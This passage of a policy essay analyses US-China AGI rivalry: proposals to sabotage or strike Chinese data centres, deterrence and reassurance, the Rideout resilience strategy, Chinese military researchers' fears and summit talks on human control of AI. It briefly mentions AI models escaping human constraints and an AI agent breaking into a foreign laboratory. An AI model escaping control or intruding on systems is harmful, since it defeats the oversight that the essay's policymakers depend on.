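The phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrived gradually or in secret. A government might believe it was in the second phase, with time for one last attempt to stop its rival, when it was already in the third. An attack would then destroy data centres without removing an AGI that the rival had already copied elsewhere. A government might also make the opposite mistake and attack a project that was still years from success.

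CNAS does not expect AGI to bring dominance automatically. A country would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence by finding tasks that it could do well and at a reasonable cost, and that could sometimes prove unworkable. Stokes considers five ways AGI could affect the balance:

- faster economic growth,
- influence over global information,
- new military capabilities,
- a large-scale loss of control,
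- political effects that follow from the other changes.

The first three would favour the country with AGI, at least at first, but a loss of control could hurt both countries. An attack that looked necessary because of the military danger might look unnecessary if the technology proved expensive or hard to use.

Even so, CNAS recommends that officials rehearse the decision to halt a Chinese AGI project, including when and how they would act. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's options for a country that has fallen behind. That country could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The final option is bombs and missiles. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes warning that this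 would be the most dangerous option and carry the greatest risk of escalation.

Both headlines make the advice sound more like a call for war than it is. Stokes recommends a rehearsal and, in the same list, talks with China about AGI. CNAS describes AGI's arrival as an assumption made for the sake of the analysis, though Wilkins and TechRadar write that Stokes treats it as inevitable.

Rehearsing an attack could make one less likely, because officials would have to say which buildings they would hit, how they knew what was inside, how much time they would gain and what China would do next. American intelligence was wrong about both the material used in China's first atomic bomb and the date of its test in 1964. An exercise that made participants act on similarly poor information might discourage them from attacking. It would be less useful if its organisers assumed that the target list was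 correct and asked only how to destroy the targets.

CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI. Theft would do more than bombing to restore the balance, and it would kill fewer people. In the two-period example, it raises *v* without a war. But a copied model would be less useful to a country that lacked the chips to run it or the engineers to adapt it, so a national project might want to keep some chips and engineers in reserve.

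TechRadar raised the strongest objection when it asked whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres for the same reason. If a state may attack a rival whose AGI could threaten it, then China may attack the United States, which is more likely to build AGI first. An American government that adopted this policy would give China an argument for attacking an American national project and a reason to prepare. TechRadar also asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI.

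The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times responded angrily in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, calling talk of armed attacks on civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The editorial stressed that CNAS has close ties to the American government and that Kurt Campbell, one of its founders, later ran Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. It also acknowledged that Stokes himself had warned of escalation and that American analysts had criticised the idea of strikes.

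The Global Times editorial was written to persuade, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese military planners privately believe. But it shows that Chinese readers may see such proposals presented as hints of future policy rather than as one think tank's exercise. The editorial also calls the proposed attack "preemptive", although it would be preventive. This difference matters legally because, as Mueller notes, a preemptive war may be legal but a merely preventive one usually isn't.

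### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into three groups. A country can make an attack look unlikely to succeed by protecting its AI projects, too costly by threatening to respond, or unnecessary by reassuring its rival. In the two-period example, protection lowers *w*, threats raise *c* and reassurance raises *v*.

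An attacker might target chip factories, power lines or the models themselves as well as data centres, and it could bribe, threaten or assassinate researchers. The defender can shoot down incoming missiles, hide, disguise or strengthen important sites, and keep spare capacity, including in allied countries. These measures work without anyone having to believe a promise or threat. But the defender pays for most of them in advance, and protecting most weak points may achieve little if the attacker can strike one that is still unprotected.

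Attacks that take few resources are especially hard to discourage through better security. If a cyberattack takes resources worth 1 per cent of the gain from success, it is worth attempting at any chance of success above 1 per cent, unless the attacker fears punishment. Better security would still limit the damage, but a national project also needs to be able to recover quickly, for example by keeping separate copies of its models and enough trained staff at a second site to restart the work.

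State control would help with some of this, because a government running the project could order expensive precautions that Mueller expects private companies to resist if they aren't convinced of the danger. But the existing American industry is hard to cripple because it is large and varied. The best design for protection would probably combine common security rules with several independent laboratories, which is closer to regulation than to a Manhattan Project.

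Mueller counts attacks on an opponent's offensive forces as a form of protection, since destroying a weapon prevents its use. Between the United States and China, such an attack could start the war it was meant to prevent. He recommends against secret attacks unless a government is confident that they are worthwhile and is prepared for them to be discovered.

Threats require less preparation because the United States already has forces strong enough to punish China, though small acts of sabotage are hard to deter this way. A precise red line can make a threat more believable, but it also shows an opponent how far it can safely go. Leaders often dislike such commitments because they limit their options. American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out several in the past decade.

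National ownership could make retaliation more credible, since an attack on a government laboratory would be harder to dismiss as a commercial dispute. Mueller mentions that a country could also deter attack by putting likely targets near civilians, so that an attacker would expect a strike to escalate. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage recommend keeping such targets away from civilians, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Their advice seems better for a project meant to reduce the risk of nuclear war, because using a city as a shield would make any mistake much more harmful.

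Reassurance is meant to make peace more attractive. Mueller's examples include joint research and technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies, and openness about the work. He also suggests that a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing a little, if America's allies seemed likely to restrain it. But reputations change slowly, people tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions, and rivals will believe a government's actions over its words when the two conflict.

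Promises of future benefits also face Fearon's commitment problem. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour, and when neither side has much reason to break the agreement. Aschenbrenner's plan offers China the benefits of superintelligence after the United States has won, when Washington would have least need to keep its word. A project that began sharing medical research or safety methods now would give Beijing something to lose by attacking. Giving China some control over the benefits, such as a share in running a joint laboratory, would reassure it more, but could also help it improve its own AI.

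Mueller also advises governments that are ahead in AI not to exaggerate AGI's military importance to a nervous rival. He recognises that Washington has little influence over how AGI is described, because companies make dramatic predictions to attract investors. The White House has used that influence to promote the label "Super Intelligence". A national project could follow Mueller's advice with almost no sacrifice by choosing a duller name and publishing a narrower purpose.

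Mueller also recommends that the United States and China look for common interests in reducing AI risks. Many forecasts assume that technology will change very quickly while relations between the two countries stay the same. He expects both countries to have new leaders before AGI arrives, but he wrote in 2025 and did not expect AGI until the 2030s. If it comes sooner, the current leaders may have to make the important decisions.

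### The Rideout strategy

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond, instead of launching missiles at the first warning. A country that can do this has less reason to panic. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their Rideout strategy, which relies on resilience and on defences against AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to work however AI develops, and they don't propose to slow that development. They want American leaders to have as many options as possible in a world with advanced AI.

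The strategy could reduce the danger of attack by either country. If American projects could recover from sabotage, China would have less to gain from it. If the United States could also defend itself against a China that got AGI first, it would have less reason to bomb Chinese data centres. In the two-period example without nuclear weapons, increasing the amount the declining state expects to keep, from 0.1 to 0.3, is enough to prevent war. CNAS's exercise would be rather different if its participants had this alternative.

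An anonymous online review, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), apparently of the Rideout paper, lists assumptions behind the case for an all-out race, including that AGI will bring advantages quickly, that these will last, that rivals won't take preventive action and that society will cope with the disruption. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be only 24 per cent. They probably aren't independent, and the connection weakens the case for racing, because a faster and more lasting advantage for the winner gives its rivals more reason to act before it wins.

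A national project based on Rideout would spend less on a single giant training run and more on protection and recovery. It might pay for spare power supplies, software that finds and repairs flaws in public networks, and defences against drones. Most of these would be useful even if AGI came late or disappointed, and many would not threaten China. But Beijing would have the same reason to fear defences against nuclear missiles as it would any other missile shield.

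Resilience could also make a dangerous AI harder to stop. If a project kept copies of its models in several countries so that no attack could destroy them all, its managers would have more places to search when a model malfunctioned or someone misused it. They would need a reliable way to shut down every copy without giving an enemy the same ability. Engineers could partly resolve this conflict, for example by keeping backup models offline until several officials agreed to restore them.

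A government that wants to be first would be hard to persuade to adopt Rideout. Its benefits are disasters that don't happen, and the money for backup sites could instead buy chips for the next model. American leaders would also have to accept that China might develop AGI first and that the United States could live with the result. A leader who thinks that outcome would be close to annihilation will not be much reassured by spare generators and better software.

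## China's response to American AI progress

Chinese leaders have said little in public about how they would respond to an American attempt to build superintelligence, so the evidence comes mostly from the writings of Chinese military researchers, the weapons China has built, how it spends money on AI, and its talks with the United States.

### What Chinese military researchers fear

On 23 November 2026 the *New York Times* published an investigation by Chris Buckley, who reviewed more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers. The studies show a growing fear that AI will help the United States find and destroy China's missiles before China can retaliate, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that China expects AI to let the United States strike as soon as a weapon leaves its hiding place or starts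 to move, according to the Taiwanese news site udn (*中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said China had to consider whether the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. Daryl Press worries about much the same combination.

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing made the most specific claim. They wrote that if the United States built AI and other technologies into its nuclear decision systems, it could cut its decision time from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. In this scenario, Clubic explains, the change would come in the steps before a launch order. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, told Buckley that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to decide whether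 to launch.

A faster decision would help an attacker less than the figure suggests, because the missile's flight time stays the same. Suppose a Chinese launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and an American missile takes 15 minutes to arrive. If the decision also takes 15 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within about 710 square kilometres by the time the warhead lands. A 90-second decision would shrink that area to about 210 square kilometres, which is still a large area for the attacker to cover. The scenario may do more harm by giving Chinese commanders less time to notice American preparations and more reason to act on the first warning.

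Chinese researchers also worry about AI in their own forces. Two military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. Others have written that an enemy could deceive Chinese systems with fake signals, maps and videos, or that officers could end up in "information cocoons", seeing only the explanations an algorithm had selected. Two professors at the Army Engineering University expect adversaries to attack the computing centres and power plants that military AI depends on. China would therefore have to protect its own data centres in any contest of mutual sabotage.

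Some of these fears are older than today's AI. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reports that Chinese experts have long worried about "non-nuclear strategic weapons", a category that grew out of improved precision guidance and information networks after the Cold War. These experts also cite American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme as an example of what China might face. They recommend precautions such as spare network capacity and infrastructure that is harder for an enemy to map, which would also help against AI.

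### What the studies can show about policy

Chinese military books and journals show what the military is researching and what it wants its officers to learn, according to Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who has studied such texts for years. She explained in ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that a military has to teach its officers, and that it has to reveal something about its weapons for them to deter anyone. But the texts don't contain China's war plans, and they can't show what its leaders were thinking when they made a decision.

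Buckley's investigation has the same limits. La Nouvelle Tribune points out that it contains no official statement from Beijing and doesn't show that AI can already locate hidden or mobile missiles. Researchers may also have reasons to emphasise a threat. The Soviet defence industry used SDI to win money for projects it already had, and a Chinese institute that works on missile survival could cite American AI progress to do the same.

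In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 Chinese military articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and in military news outlets. Most of the research was about improving "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, with logistics a distant second. The researchers found little about escalation or about AI that escapes human control, both of which Western specialists discuss often.

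The two reviews don't necessarily conflict. The RAND team relied heavily on engineering journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, where essays on nuclear strategy would mostly be out of place, while Buckley also read civilian work and later studies. The RAND review does include one clear warning about stability, from Shi Haiming and two co-authors at the National University of Defense Technology, who wrote that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military intervention by a "hegemonic country". To explain the general silence, Wang and colleagues suggest that officers may not appreciate the risks, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilian experts.

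If Chinese officers haven't thought about escalation, they could connect AI to early warning or targeting without seeing how an American president might interpret it. If they have thought about it in secret, they may be more careful than their journals suggest, but Washington can't count on that. Wang and colleagues recommend unofficial talks on these neglected subjects.

Procurement requests are better evidence of what the armed forces want. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines what AI the Chinese military wanted for command, surveillance and targeting, using thousands of requests for proposals that the military published in 2023 and 2024. A request doesn't show that the military has a working system. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of faster combat decisions and cooperation between robots, and no evidence of systems in use.

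In July 2026 Xi Jinping met senior officials to discuss military uses of AI. The Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, is studying how AI could help those missiles get past defences. Both suggest high-level interest in military AI, but neither shows that Xi takes the American threat as seriously as the researchers do.

### How far AI explains the nuclear build-up

Fear of the current generation of AI can't have started China's nuclear build-up, although fear of precision weapons and missile defences may have contributed to it. Less than three weeks after he took power in late 2012, Xi ordered his generals to prepare for a possible nuclear confrontation with a powerful adversary, according to Do Rzeczy's *Chiny budują swój arsenał nuklearny. W tle wojna na Ukrainie*, which summarises an earlier *New York Times* report. Independent analysts spotted China's new silo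 fields in commercial satellite images in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Chinese strategists have also wanted nuclear weapons for leverage. Chen Jiaqi, a researcher at China's National Defence University, wrote in 2021 that a strong deterrent could make an enemy back down without a war, and that the state with the most advanced deterrent weapons would have a powerful voice in peacetime. Other Chinese analysts have noted that Russian nuclear threats discouraged Western governments from giving Ukraine more help. This motive would remain even if American AI posed no danger to Chinese missiles.

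Beijing's official explanation is more modest. In a November 2025 white paper, the government promised to keep China's nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and repeated its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, according to Liang (2026) of the Arms Control Association. But that minimum depends on how many warheads China expects to survive an attack. If China wanted 100 to survive and expected one in five to do so, it would need 500. If it decided that AI had cut the survival rate to one in ten, it would need 1,000, and could double its arsenal without changing its stated policy.

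China's 320 or so new silos make more sense as a way to use up an attacker's warheads than as a response to AI that finds hidden missiles, since the silos are already visible in satellite images. Liang reports an American intelligence assessment that China has put missiles in about a third of the silos at its new bases. An attacker who couldn't tell which silos were loaded would have to target all of them, using about 640 warheads at two per silo. If AI could identify the loaded ones from traffic, radio signals or small changes in satellite images, about 215 warheads would be enough. AI could therefore undo some of the protection the silos provide.

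In July 2026 China also test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine. Fear of American AI would explain submarine missiles better than silos, because submarines are harder to find. But the missile and its submarine take many years to develop, so China probably decided to build them before the recent advances in AI.

The slow growth of the stockpile in 2025 doesn't suggest a sudden reaction either, although China could not have expanded production immediately. Clearer evidence of a response to AI would be a rush to build decoys and separate communications networks, or a decision to keep many more warheads on their launchers so that China could fire them on warning. Buckley reported that Chinese fears about AI could also make Beijing less willing to accept limits on its arsenal.

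### Whether Beijing is racing for AGI

At an event in Washington in the spring of 2025, the technology specialist Harry Krejsa asked why the American lead in AI had not already caused more trouble. He said that if he were Xi and believed what some laboratories were saying, he would find such a lead "nearly intolerable". In *China's AI Strategy*, Rinehart (2025) thought the question showed how differently the two countries approached AI. Chinese officials may have stayed fairly calm because they weren't competing for the same thing.

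Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee much the same in April 2026. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) states that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, science and government services, and are not aiming for AGI. Their "AI Plus" initiative encourages industries to adopt the technology. Robotics is a priority of the latest five-year plan and a main target of a new $138 billion state investment fund.

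Spending on computing power supports this view. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Four American companies together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the balance of power would presumably try harder to close that gap. But American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so China's lower spending could reflect a shortage of chips as well as a lack of interest.

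China has a crash programme to build a self-sufficient semiconductor industry, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held 90 per cent or more before 2023. Chinese chipmakers hope to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one to two years. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's, but companies can connect many weaker chips into a powerful system. This added capacity would help with ordinary business software and would also let China join a race to AGI later.

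China's emphasis on robots is ambiguous too. According to American Affairs, some Chinese experts doubt that larger language models will reach general intelligence, and think AI will get there by learning from the physical world through robots and self-driving cars. For them, a robot factory is part of the route to AGI. But the more influential view in practice and in policy, according to the journal, is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity.

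Chinese companies mostly behave like fast followers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chan thinks distillation is a serious problem but can't explain all of China's progress, because Chinese researchers have published real innovations. Some of these companies may still want to win the race, since DeepSeek and Alibaba say they hope to build AGI.

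The CNAS study by Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of China's aims and concludes that the truth is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI development the way it guides Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. This is a sensible reading of the evidence. Government policy mainly promotes the adoption of AI, most companies are fast followers, and the ambition to build AGI is strongest in a few laboratories. A secret state programme is possible, but it would need large numbers of scarce chips.

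Chinese official language about AI has recently become more alarmed. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is evidence that the Party now takes very powerful AI seriously. That could lead it to seek limits on AI, but a leadership that believes an intelligence explosion is possible also has more reason to fear that the United States will start one.

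### How China's aims would affect its reaction

If China were racing to build AGI, it would probably see an American national project as an attempt to win, and it could respond by merging its own laboratories. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it might also expect to lose. Its motive to sabotage the American project would then be strongest.

Secrecy would hurt China more if its strategy is to copy American advances quickly. Chinese companies learn from American models they can use and research they can read, and a sealed government project would offer neither. Beijing would therefore have more reason to spy on the project, but less reason to destroy it while it hoped to copy it. Very good American security could weaken that restraint, because China would gain nothing by leaving intact a project it could not copy.

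A Chinese government that prioritized adopting AI over racing to AGI would have the least reason to attack. It might welcome a project that drew American chips and engineers away from commercial products. But this would depend on its leaders believing that AGI was distant or of limited use. An American breakthrough could change their minds within weeks, when they were further behind than if they had raced from the start. Fearon's theory of preventive war suggests that such a sudden expectation of decline is particularly dangerous.

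China's economic aims are also weak evidence about its nuclear fears. The Rocket Force could worry about software that finds missile launchers without believing in AGI. Chinese leaders could think the American race to superintelligence is a waste of money and still add warheads in response to the military systems it produces.

### The talks from Lima to Washington

China and the United States held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Chinese government's summary made the same point. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025),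 Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, cites the agreement as a sign of growing international consensus.

The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't restrict the use of AI to find missiles, analyse warnings or recommend targets, the uses that most worry the Chinese researchers. According to Buckley's investigation, it also didn't lead to official talks about AI in nuclear decisions.

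Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The easiest common ground was preventing terrorists and criminal gangs from misusing AI, which worries both governments, as South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) notes. Trump and Xi Jinping also adopted the phrase "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Chinese officials use it to describe the whole relationship, including trade and cooperation against drugs, so it doesn't mean the two countries have agreed on how to keep their nuclear forces stable.

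In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the name of the new channel, the U.S.-China AI Dialogue, and said Washington had proposed a notification mechanism. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports that when Xi met Trump in Washington later that week, he put AI first among the subjects for discussion and called for it to remain "always under human control". Trump had already written online that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. According to China's more specific official account, quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

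A notification mechanism could be useful if it covered accidents such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign laboratory. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought the September summit would most likely produce a hotline and a promise of further talks. He said the hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how seriously each government took it.

### What the Shenzhen meetings settled

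Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Vladimir Putin joined them for a separate three-way summit. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints all four points of the summit's declaration, which concern the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials and nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI, but in the last point the three governments promise a dialogue on nuclear risks, which could include AI if they wanted it to.

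Accounts of the meeting between Trump and Xi are harder to reconcile. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised the two presidents' differences.

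The Chinese account supports a weaker version of Bessent's claim. Xi proposed that the two countries work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The sentence reporting this proposal doesn't mention military operations. The Chinese side used different wording when it reported an agreement, as in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which says the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for their relationship.

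Trump and Xi may well have reached an oral understanding, since Bessent's description is close to what Xi has repeatedly said he wants. But according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and what a person must do to be "involved".

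Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement because it covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones. It is also looser, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. An officer who had 90 seconds to approve an AI's recommendation would be involved but have little chance to find out whether it was wrong. An agreement that addressed the Chinese researchers' fears would need to give people enough time to check a warning, or keep AI away from some of the data that would help it track missiles. Neither government has publicly proposed either measure.

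The meetings have not slowed the competition either. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said the understanding on military AI would not affect the contest for AI supremacy. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

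### Russia's position

Russia shares China's fear of a disarming strike, though its public complaints have mostly concerned missile defences and precision weapons. In a joint statement in May 2024, the two countries condemned American preparations for non-nuclear "decapitation" strikes and promised to cooperate more on AI, according to Zonebourse's *Qu'est-ce que le partenariat stratégique "nouvelle ère" de Poutine et Xi ?*. Since at least May 2025, they have also jointly objected to Golden Dome and to attacks on missiles before launch, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*. AI could help with such an attack by finding the missiles or breaking into their control systems.

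Russia has a much larger arsenal than China and a much weaker AI industry, so it has less to fear from an early American lead but little hope of matching it. Putin has offered few clues about how he would react to an American national AI project. After the Shenzhen summit, he said the declaration set no ambitious goals and nobody would be forced to comply with it.
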